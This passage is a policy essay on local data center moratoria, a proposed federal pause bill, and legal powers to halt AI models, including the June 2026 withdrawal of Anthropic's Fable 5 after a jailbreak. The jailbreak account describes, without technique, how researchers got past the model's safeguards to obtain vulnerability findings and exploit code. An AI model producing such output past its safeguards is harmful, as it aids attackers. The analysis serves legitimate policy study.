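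The available counts are regional, not national. In November 2026, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026) found moratoria in eight of the 15 counties along Georgia's I-95 corridor. An online data set, *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), lists the state's pauses with the date, legal basis, trigger and outcome of each. Such lists go out of date quickly. For example, the entry for Brooks County described its pause as active on April 29, but the pause would lapse on May 2 unless the county extended it. A count of pauses is also a poor measure of how much construction they stopped, because several counties had no applications when they imposed theirs.

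### Six counties compared

The table shows where six counties stood by early December 2026. "None reported" means only that local coverage mentions none.

| County | First pause | Hearing | Stated reason | Exemptions | Renewals | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb, Georgia | 100 days from July 2025 | Before renewals | Study effects, write rules, protect power and water supplies | Existing centers, but not their expansion; earlier applications | At least four, now to March 2027 | Board rejected the rules |
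| Cherokee, Georgia | 30 days from July 2026 | None reported | Research and write rules | None reported | One, of 180 days | Pause runs into early 2027 |
| Bulloch, Georgia | 90 days from February 2026 | Before the renewal | Decide whether to allow or prohibit data centers | None reported | One, to December 31, 2026 | Board started a ban, then rejected it |
| Rockdale, Georgia | Length not reported | None reported | Study infrastructure and zoning | None reported | At least one, to September 8, 2026 | No later renewal reported |
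| Baltimore County, Maryland | Until January 2027 | None reported | Planning study | None reported | One, to December 31, 2027 | Pause continues |
| Durham County, North Carolina | Nine months from August 2026 | Before the vote | Study and write rules | Centers under 100,000 square feet | None | Draft rules due in December |

According to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026), Cherokee County officials planned from the start to extend the county's 30-day moratorium in August. The county had no rules for data centers, but also no pending applications. A California court would probably have rejected the pause because no approval was imminent.

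Rockdale County tied its pause on new data center applications to a rewrite of its entire development code, so any delay in the rewrite is a reason to prolong the pause. FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County* (2026) noted that the county's announcement of the extension did not specify which infrastructure gaps its first review had found.

Durham County set a more realistic length at the outset and published a schedule, so anyone can check along the way whether the county is late. In *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*, Deputy County Manager Maurice Jones (2026) said staff expected to finish a draft ordinance by December, send it to the planning commission in early 2027 and have it adopted by May, when the pause ends.

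The county also considered pausing all data centers but worried about companies that needed small ones, especially in Research Triangle Park, a large business campus. Most of its 15 to 20 existing centers are small. Floor area is easy to check but only a rough guide to the burden on the grid. A thousand server racks drawing 20 kilowatts each need 20 megawatts but could probably fit in a building well under Durham's limit.

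Some residents at the hearing asked for a 32-month moratorium with no exemptions, according to ABC11's *Durham County leaders weigh data center moratorium with exemptions through 2027* (2026). A speaker for the park's 400 companies asked the board to pass the moratorium as written. North Carolina ties a moratorium's length to the work to be done during it, so 32 months would have been hard to defend when staff thought they could finish in nine.

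### DeKalb County's renewals

DeKalb County, in metro Atlanta, adopted its first pause, lasting 100 days, in July 2025, according to Citizen Portal, which summarizes public meetings. The board extended it in October and again on December 16. The staff draft for the December vote, *A Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on the Acceptance of Applications* (2025), proposed an end date of March 26, 2026, but the board chose June 23.

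The draft has several of the usual safeguards. The pause expires by default, existing centers can keep operating, and two county departments must study how data centers affect health, safety and welfare. But the findings give little detail, mentioning access to power and water without any figures, and the draft sets no schedule for the study.

In December 2025, DeKalb County Commissioner Ted Terry asked for a 12-month moratorium on data centers, long enough for an independent study of their environmental and health effects. The board rejected this 4 to 3, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2025). On June 9, 2026, Terry proposed another year and a colleague proposed nine months. WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the county attorney advised the board to listen to its planners about how much time they needed. The board extended the moratorium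 by 100 days, to September 30.

Some residents thought that was too short. "We would have preferred a year," Jan Dunaway, a local soil and water official, told CBS News in *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium through September*. She doubted that the county could complete the studies needed to keep residents safe. But the pause had already lasted 11 months, and the county had not commissioned the independent study. It was still considering one in October, when the pause was set to run through March, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *DeKalb County considers environmental impact study on data centers*. The residents were right that evidence was missing, but a longer pause would not have produced it unless the county ordered the study. A work plan that named the study, its cost and its due date would have made it obvious in 2025 that the study was missing.

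Two weeks after the June extension, the board unanimously rejected the rules that the pause was supposed to produce. The draft, which DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* (2026) summarizes, was the staff's fourth. It would have:

- capped a data center campus at 1 million square feet
- kept centers in industrial areas at least 500 feet from residential land in most cases
- required cooling systems that recycle their water, or others that reduce its use
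- made applicants submit studies of noise, water, energy, sewers and power lines

The DeKalb Commission had voted that morning to postpone the decision until August. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (2026), one of the two commissioners who reopened the matter explained only that she and the public wanted the rules denied. At least a dozen residents had spoken against the draft, some because the county had published it less than a week earlier and others because they wanted no data centers at all.

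The rejection left the county's code without any mention of data centers, so opponents now depend on the board to keep renewing the pause. They also face a proposed campus in south DeKalb that the pause did not cover. Residents who track the project put it at roughly 2 million square feet, twice the rejected cap, and told CBS News that it remained under review because the developer had applied before the pause. It is uncertain whether the cap would have applied to an earlier application. The December draft also barred officials from granting or denying permits for new data centers, including those with earlier applications. Read literally, it would let staff review the campus but not approve it until the pause ended.

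### Bulloch County's turn toward a ban

Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, paused data centers in February 2026 and set a hearing for May 5, before the first 90 days ran out. Chairman David Bennett had asked for the pause so that no company would arrive before the county had rules. The board wrote in its resolution that the purpose was to research whether data centers "should be prohibited or allowed" (quoted in The Georgia Virtue, *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium*, 2026), so a ban was possible from the start.

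Before the hearing, planning staff published draft rules that would have allowed some data centers. The Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026) describes the hearing. Frank Davis, a retired surgeon, praised the draft and asked for more study. Frank Bedell, who was running for the board in a primary two weeks later, wanted the county to refuse data centers whatever the studies found. Commissioner Toby Conner, whose seat Bedell was seeking, then called for a "flat no". Bennett repeated that nobody had proposed a data center to the county. The board extended the pause to December 31 and voted 5 to 0 to start drafting a ban.

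A ban required an ordinary zoning amendment, with public notice, a recommendation from the planning board and another hearing. In July, the planning board backed the ban 5 to 1. In August, the commissioners postponed their vote, and staff presented a new draft that would allow data centers in certain areas. On September 1, the commissioners rejected the ban 4 to 3, with Chair Bennett breaking the tie, as the Statesboro Herald reported in *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair's tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). The moratorium stayed in force, and the commissioners decided to appoint 21 citizens to study the subject.

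Bulloch's commissioners voted unanimously in May, during early voting, to ban data centers, but that vote alone could not enact the ban. The slower procedure for permanent rules gave them four months to reconsider. It did not settle the question, and the working group had less than four months before the pause was due to end.

The county's pause also covered only unincorporated land, meaning land outside any city. In June, Statesboro, a city in the county, passed an ordinance allowing data centers on sites of up to 50 acres with a special permit. Two months later, the city's planning commission backed rezoning land just inside the city limits for a data center with about 230,000 square feet of floor space, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro city planning board recommends zoning change for Burkhalter Rd. data center*. Neighbors on the county side would be exposed to any noise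 but could not vote in city elections.

### Renewals while waiting for others

Baltimore County's council extended its pause on data centers by almost a year before it received the study that the pause was meant to allow. The planning board's report was due on October 1 and the first pause ran until January, so the council could have read the report before it voted. Councilman David Marks wanted time to review the report and see what the state legislature did. WMAR's *Baltimore County Council extends data center development pause through December 2027* reports that Councilman Izzy Patoka said almost everyone he had spoken to opposed data centers in the county. A study will not answer that objection, which is an argument for a permanent ban.

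In October, Charlotte, North Carolina, extended a 150-day pause by 11 months, leaving existing permits valid. WHQR's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026) explains that state law prevents local governments from making the zoning on a piece of land more restrictive, and that the council hopes the legislature will change this in 2027. The extension may be vulnerable in court, because North Carolina requires new facts to justify an extension, and this law already existed when the pause began. The same state law could weaken whatever rules Durham County adopts.

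Marietta, Georgia, had hoped to hire Georgia Tech for $52,000 to consult residents and draft a data center ordinance, but the university withdrew. One councilwoman believed that the sudden death of a project manager had made the city's timetable impossible. In November, the council set aside a simpler ordinance and adopted a new moratorium for all of 2027, starting when the first one ended. *Marietta delays data center decisions until 2028* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Mayor Steve Tumlin did not think the city could extend the original moratorium, because moratoria must be temporary and have a specific purpose. He also feared that developers would sue if the city could not show a clear need for more time.

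A new moratorium that has the same scope and starts the day after the old one ends affects developers the same way an extension would, and California's law would not allow it. Marietta had a better reason than most to renew, since it had tried to get the work done, but a shorter renewal would have been enough to find another consultant.

Lexington, Kentucky, also hurried its renewal. Its council voted 10 to 1 to suspend its rules so it could pass a one-year extension immediately, according to LEX 18's *Lexington Urban County Council unanimously extends data center moratorium for one year*. Liz Sheehan, who opposed suspending the rules, supported the extension but wanted more public input first. Haste is harder to justify for a renewal than for a first pause, because the council knows the end date months ahead and can schedule a hearing before then.

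### The case against a pause

Officials who oppose pauses mostly argue that their community will lose money to its neighbors. WHQR's *Davidson commissioners remain divided on data centers, but will revisit potential moratorium* (2026) reports that Karen Watford, a commissioner in Davidson, North Carolina, warned that even a four-month pause would send companies to nearby counties. The board of Stokes County, also in North Carolina, voted 3 to 2 in September to rezone about 1,800 acres for a data center. Commissioner Sonya Cox, a former school board member, recalled begging for money to repair school roofs after voters had rejected higher taxes.

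Developers add that a county can get what it wants by bargaining over a particular project. WHQR's *Inside Stokes County's latest vote on the Project Delta data center* (2026) reports that the Stokes developer tightened its commitments on noise, energy and water several times between January and September. The developer had to apply twice because a procedural problem voided the county's first approval. One commissioner still complained that he had not had enough time to review the latest changes, so counties that bargain still need deadlines and notice.

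Bargaining also works only if the public knows about it. In Effingham County, on the Georgia coast, officials kept a planned $20 billion OpenAI data center secret for months before its announcement in July 2026. The county's zoning already allowed it, so it needed no public vote. When residents protested, OpenAI extended an earth bank and a belt of trees and shrubs meant to reduce noise. In November, the county commission approved the preliminary site plan and postponed a vote on a moratorium until January, partly to consult the county's cities. OpenAI planned to start construction in early 2027, so a moratorium would probably affect only later projects.

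Commissioner Roger Burdette pointed to benefits that OpenAI had promised, including free school lunches across the district and a tax agreement that could lower homeowners' bills. These benefits are substantial, and residents who welcome them may be less likely to attend a hearing than those who live beside the site. But the county negotiated them before most people could ask how much water and power the data center would use or how much noise it would make.

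Opponents of the Effingham project have filed three lawsuits, one alleging conspiracy and racketeering. Developers have less reason to sue over a local pause, because they can build in another county sooner than a court is likely to rule. Their bargaining position weakens as more neighboring counties adopt pauses.

### Statewide pauses

A statewide pause prevents developers from avoiding a local moratorium by moving to the next county. New York has had one since July 2026, under Governor Hochul's executive order on state environmental permits. In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms proposed a statewide pause during the 2026 campaign. Tumlin told Jackson that the proposal had influenced Marietta's decision to wait another year.

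If the state does not act, each county might keep renewing its pause in the hope of a state law, while nobody studies the local water supply. A state can deal with electricity prices better than a county can, because a power grid serves many counties, but the state would still need local facts about roads, sewers and neighbors.

### What a pause on buildings can settle

DeKalb's rejected rules show what a county can investigate during a pause. An engineer can predict how much water a cooling system will lose, test the noise at the property line and calculate whether a sewer has enough capacity. If the results are unacceptable, the county can require different equipment or refuse the site.

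These studies cannot show whether the AI models running in a data center are safe. The county has no authority over how a company in another state trains a model, and the same model can affect DeKalb's residents while running in Texas. One opponent told DeKalb's commissioners that AI exists to watch people and take their jobs. Moving the building 750 feet from his house would address neither concern. After the vote, the county's planners acknowledged that their project could not address all the community's concerns.

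The effect of relocation also depends on the kind of harm. Moving a noisy data center to an industrial site far from homes helps the original neighbors and perhaps leaves nobody worse off, but the danger from a model remains wherever the computers that train it are moved. Many local pauses together might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but no county can tell how much its own pause contributes, or what safety research would have to show before the pause could end.

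### The federal data center bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would use a pause on buildings to address the risks of AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. A site would count as an AI data center if it met either of two tests:

- It is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill does not define.
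- It has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid to cool the hardware.

The 20-megawatt threshold applies only to the second test. The pause would therefore cover a 5-megawatt site that ran AI models at scale, as well as a 30-megawatt site with liquid cooling that did no AI work.

From the day it became law, the bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing "construction or upgrading" of these centers. Half-finished projects would have to stop, whereas New York's 2026 data center bill exempts them. Existing centers could keep operating, but a company might not be able to replace old chips with faster ones, because this bill counts server racks as part of a data center and does not define an upgrade. This bill also has no hardship exemption.

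The pause would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- affected communities can reject them
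- they create union jobs

A later Congress could also repeal the pause, so the list is more a political commitment than a legal barrier. Either way, the pause would continue by default, and a minority of senators or a president might be able to block its end. This default is easiest to defend for a catastrophic risk and much harder for a dispute over subsidies or union contracts, yet the bill makes the end of the pause depend on all of these.

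The bill's findings consist mainly of warnings about AI from executives and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. However, the quarterly reports the bill requires from the Secretary of Energy would cover data centers' water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to get this information, which would help counties like DeKalb. The reports would not have to cover what the models can do or how their developers test them, so they would give Congress little help in designing the product reviews that the bill also requires.

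The pause could still slow AI development, since training larger models generally takes more computing power. To stop companies from building abroad instead, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. But developers could keep training new models in their existing centers, and better algorithms would let them get more capable models from the same chips.

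## Government stops on AI models and the law now in force

In June 2026, the US government forced two AI models off the market for almost three weeks. Congress has given no agency a specific power to stop an AI model, so officials used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad. The order applied to only one company, so it was closer to a provisional order than to a moratorium. But it is the clearest American example of a government stopping a frontier model that people were already using.

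### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful hacking requests. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

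Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11.

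The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

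US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the letter covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Officials gave more than one reason. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over Mythos. After they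 approved a list of 111 organizations that could use it, the company added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same ones, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop nearly every new model.

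Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Fable's safeguards were adequate. Those safeguards stood between the public and Mythos's hacking abilities, and someone had found a way past one of them within days. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, which would explain why the government treated a similar jailbreak differently.

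### The return in stages

Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. The models then returned in steps:

- **June 26:** Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5.
- **June 30:** He withdrew the controls on both models.
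- **July 1:** Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

The main fix was a new classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, assessed the changes. A US official said both agencies had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

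Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought well of the original safeguards but still wanted this gap closed. Neither account gives a standard the models had to meet. The sequence of repair, testing and gradual return resembled the end of the Boeing groundings, but the FAA published the changes it required.

### How the directive compares with the safeguards

| Safeguard | In the June 12 letter | What happened informally or later |
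|---|---|---|
| Published legal basis | Cited, but the government did not publish the letter | Bloomberg published it on June 16 |
| Findings | A risk of military-intelligence use, without supporting facts | Sacks described the jailbreak in public |
| Notice and hearing | No hearing | A 90-minute warning by telephone, then meetings |
| End date | None | Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days |
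| Exemptions | Anthropic could apply for licenses | A list of exempt organizations after two weeks |
| Court review | None before the order took effect | A customer sued on June 23 |
| Conditions for return | None reported | Sacks said the controls would end once the jailbreak was fixed |

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a letter notifying one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that such letters take effect without public notice or comment and that Commerce does not normally publish them. The department had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

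Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. A user types a request and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

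Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, found the government's authority at least plausible. Instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology, in which case providing them to a foreigner through a model would be an export. But the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. The government's case is strongest for Anthropic employees who have access to the model weights, and much weaker for ordinary customers abroad.

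Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that the letter cited a fear of foreign military intelligence. The letter seems to have named a kind of danger without explaining how these models created it, much as Norwalk declared that shelters were a threat before studying them. The government may have had good reasons to keep the evidence secret from the public, but by June 12 it had given even Anthropic only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak and a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it could dispute the finding, but it had to guess whether the government had other evidence.

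Written findings would also have helped the government answer the suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. This history does not prove that the government had a hidden motive, since Amazon's report was real and several agencies worked on the repair.

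On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked for the facts behind the order, the test results, the criteria for restoring access, the timetable and the name of the decision-maker. North Carolina law would require a town to include several of those answers in a moratorium ordinance. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the law sets for identifying an emerging technology. Outsiders cannot judge whether it did, or how strong the government's evidence was, because only the letter became public, not the evaluations behind it.

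The lack of an end date turned out to do little damage. The letter applied "until further notice", but the controls lasted 18 days, well under the 60 days that the EPA's emergency orders can last without a lawsuit. If the talks had failed, though, Anthropic would have had no set date for the controls to expire. Sacks said on June 13 that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The company could meet that condition, but according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which, as far as security experts know, no developer can build.

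For the two weeks before the June 26 exemptions, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models without a license, although some of them may have been among the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. The FAA had avoided this problem by allowing flights for testing and repairs from the first day of the 737 MAX grounding. The exemptions were also fragile, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

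Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued on June 23, calling the harm to its business "existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion is a California software company with developers in Canada. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit. Legion would have had a difficult case anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the main judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. The companies that overturned the first deepwater drilling pause had relied on those provisions. A challenger to an export control generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

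Emergency orders against one party are easier to defend if a prompt hearing follows. Anthropic got meetings within days, but they were with the same administration that had issued the order, and there was no deadline for a decision. A less valuable company, or one that officials were less eager to see back in business, might have waited much longer.

### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which instead directed officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Perez, the section creating the framework expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, a requirement to get approval in advance. The order also does not specify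 who may halt a model.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the preclearance system that the order had disclaimed. This is a fair complaint about policy, since a developer that had read the order would not have expected to need a license ten days later. It is weaker as a legal argument because the disclaimer limits only one section of the order and does not affect Commerce's export powers under other laws.

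The administration delayed the full release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, without issuing an order. It asked OpenAI to wait, and the company complied under protest. According to Axios, the model was still on hold on July 3, two days after Fable's return, and the company was discussing it with officials every day. OpenAI released it on July 9. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024.

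| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the stop | A binding letter with penalties | A request |
| Stage | After release | Before full release |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | Voluntary agreements |
| What a court could review | The letter | Probably nothing |

A request for a delay does not disrupt existing customers, and the company can end the delay if the government's demands become unreasonable. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening. A person familiar with the Fable episode told Axios that it had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not defy the White House. The government also does not have to make findings, set an end date or publish its reasons for an informal delay. Federal law on AI models has no equivalent to Oregon's rule against undeclared moratoria.

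The delay is some evidence that the administration's concerns extended beyond Anthropic. It is also a reason to expect more informal stops, because this one was easier for the government to obtain and almost impossible to challenge.

### Stopping powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act separates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, from AI systems, the products that people use. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

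For AI systems, national authorities act first:

- **Article 79:** If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority must restrict or ban the system itself.
- **Article 82:** If a high-risk system follows all the rules but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the danger.
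- **Article 83:** If a company fails to correct a formal defect, such as missing technical documents, the authority can restrict the system or have it recalled.

The Act takes its hearing rules from the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. An authority must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 94 extends these rights to providers of general-purpose models. If the Commission had stopped Fable 5 under Article 93, it could have acted on the first evening, but it would have had to give Anthropic written reasons.

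A company can challenge a national ban in that country's courts and a binding Commission decision in the EU's own courts. The Commission's decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. Other member states and the Commission also have three months to object to a national ban under Article 79. If any of them objects, the Commission decides within six months of being notified whether the ban was justified. If it was not, the country must lift it.

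These deadlines apply to the review of a stop and do not limit how long it can last, so a justified ban has no end date. That is reasonable when a product breaks a specific rule, because the company can fix the violation and put the product back on the market. It is harder to defend under Article 82, where the company has already followed every rule and must show that a danger has gone.

### Korea and Vietnam

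South Korea has two laws with different triggers. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt shutdown measures, so a company could receive a request it has no technical means to carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no dedicated body to use it.

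Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, works more slowly. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of the Act, but only after an investigation has found one. Such an order could stop a service whose operator had neglected its safety duties, but it would be little use against a model that had begun to cause harm an hour earlier.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act.

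The Vietnamese law also gives operators of systems that were already running when it took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. The systems can keep operating during that time, but the authority can have them suspended or shut down if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. This avoids a weakness of New York's cryptocurrency pause, which could not stop one plant from expanding because the plant's renewal application predated the law.

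| Power | Trigger | Hearing in the provision | Time limit on the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | None | None |
| Korea, order under the AI act | A violation found by an investigation | None | None |
| Vietnam, suspension after an incident | A serious incident | None | "Temporary", with no stated length |
| Vietnam, existing systems | A risk of serious harm | None | None |

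None of these four provisions includes its own appeal process either, so a company would have to rely on each country's general administrative law. In Korea, that law normally requires an agency to give notice and hear objections before it issues an adverse order, with an exception for urgent threats to public safety. The exception would probably cover an emergency shutdown, where a mistaken order could do the most damage.

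### A survey of forty instruments

Perez looked for stopping powers in 40 laws, treaties, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. He included instruments that mainly govern AI systems or services. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. He does not consider the list complete.

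An instrument counted if it did at least one of three things with legal force: let a public authority order a halt, require a company to carry one out, or require the ability to halt to be built into the system. Suspending a single user did not count, nor did a duty to report an incident. Seven of the 40 qualified:

- the EU AI Act
- Korea's two framework acts
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence
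- China's rules on generative AI services and on human-like chatbots
- California's AI Transparency Act

Only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mainly stop a service or its use. California's law, for instance, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. That requirement would not help against a model that hacks other computers.

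The proportion, 17.5%, depends heavily on what counts as one instrument. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has a stopping requirement. If they counted as a single entry, the proportion would be seven out of 28, or 25%. Several other entries, such as the OECD's AI principles and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are voluntary and so cannot contain a binding requirement. The survey's rules also exclude export-control law, which the US government used in June. The count therefore understates governments' power to stop AI, some of which comes from laws with no procedure designed for AI.

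Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified under his instructions. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing. The missing element was legal authority in 506 of the 632, partly because Perez classified the spread of deepfakes as a legal gap. For AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, the missing element in 30 of 35 cases was the technology to stop them. New legal powers would do little in those cases unless developers also had to build a working means of shutdown.

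The widest gap is that none of the 40 instruments states who may authorize a stopped system's return to service or what evidence that person needs. A company stopped for a violation can at least infer that it must correct the violation, but it has no such guide when the order is based on danger, as with a Korean emergency shutdown or a Vietnamese suspension of an existing system. Anthropic repaired its safeguards, government testers examined them and access returned in stages, but no AI law required any of those steps. If Commerce had kept the controls in place after the tests, Anthropic could not have cited a rule specifying what more it had to prove.

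## Proposed laws that would let the United States pause AI development

Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI models, but its members proposed several in the second half of 2026. Most of the proposals would let officials stop a single company's model in an emergency. One would pause a whole class of AI development until a new government department had written rules for it.

The most detailed procedure is in section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. Most of the bill deals with safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

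### The finding that section 8 requires

Before issuing a final order, the secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and put the facts and main reasons in writing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

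The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. That would be easier to prove than the immediate threat California's courts require a city to show, though a judge might hold the government to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that weaker models could find the same software flaws. That defense would not fit the exclusion, because the weaker models are also AI models. Anthropic also argued that the flaws were already known, which might fit.

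An order must also state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the risk. The secretary must lift the order once the criteria are met or the risk has passed, and must answer a company's request to lift it within 14 days. None of the 40 laws and policies in Perez's survey has a comparable rule on returning a model to service.

### From the first order to the last renewal

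The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing the finding. The company normally gets notice first and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so even the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had in June might be enough. If the danger is too urgent for any notice, the secretary must explain why in writing and promptly give the company a chance to fix the problem afterward.

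The main deadlines run from the day the company receives the provisional order:

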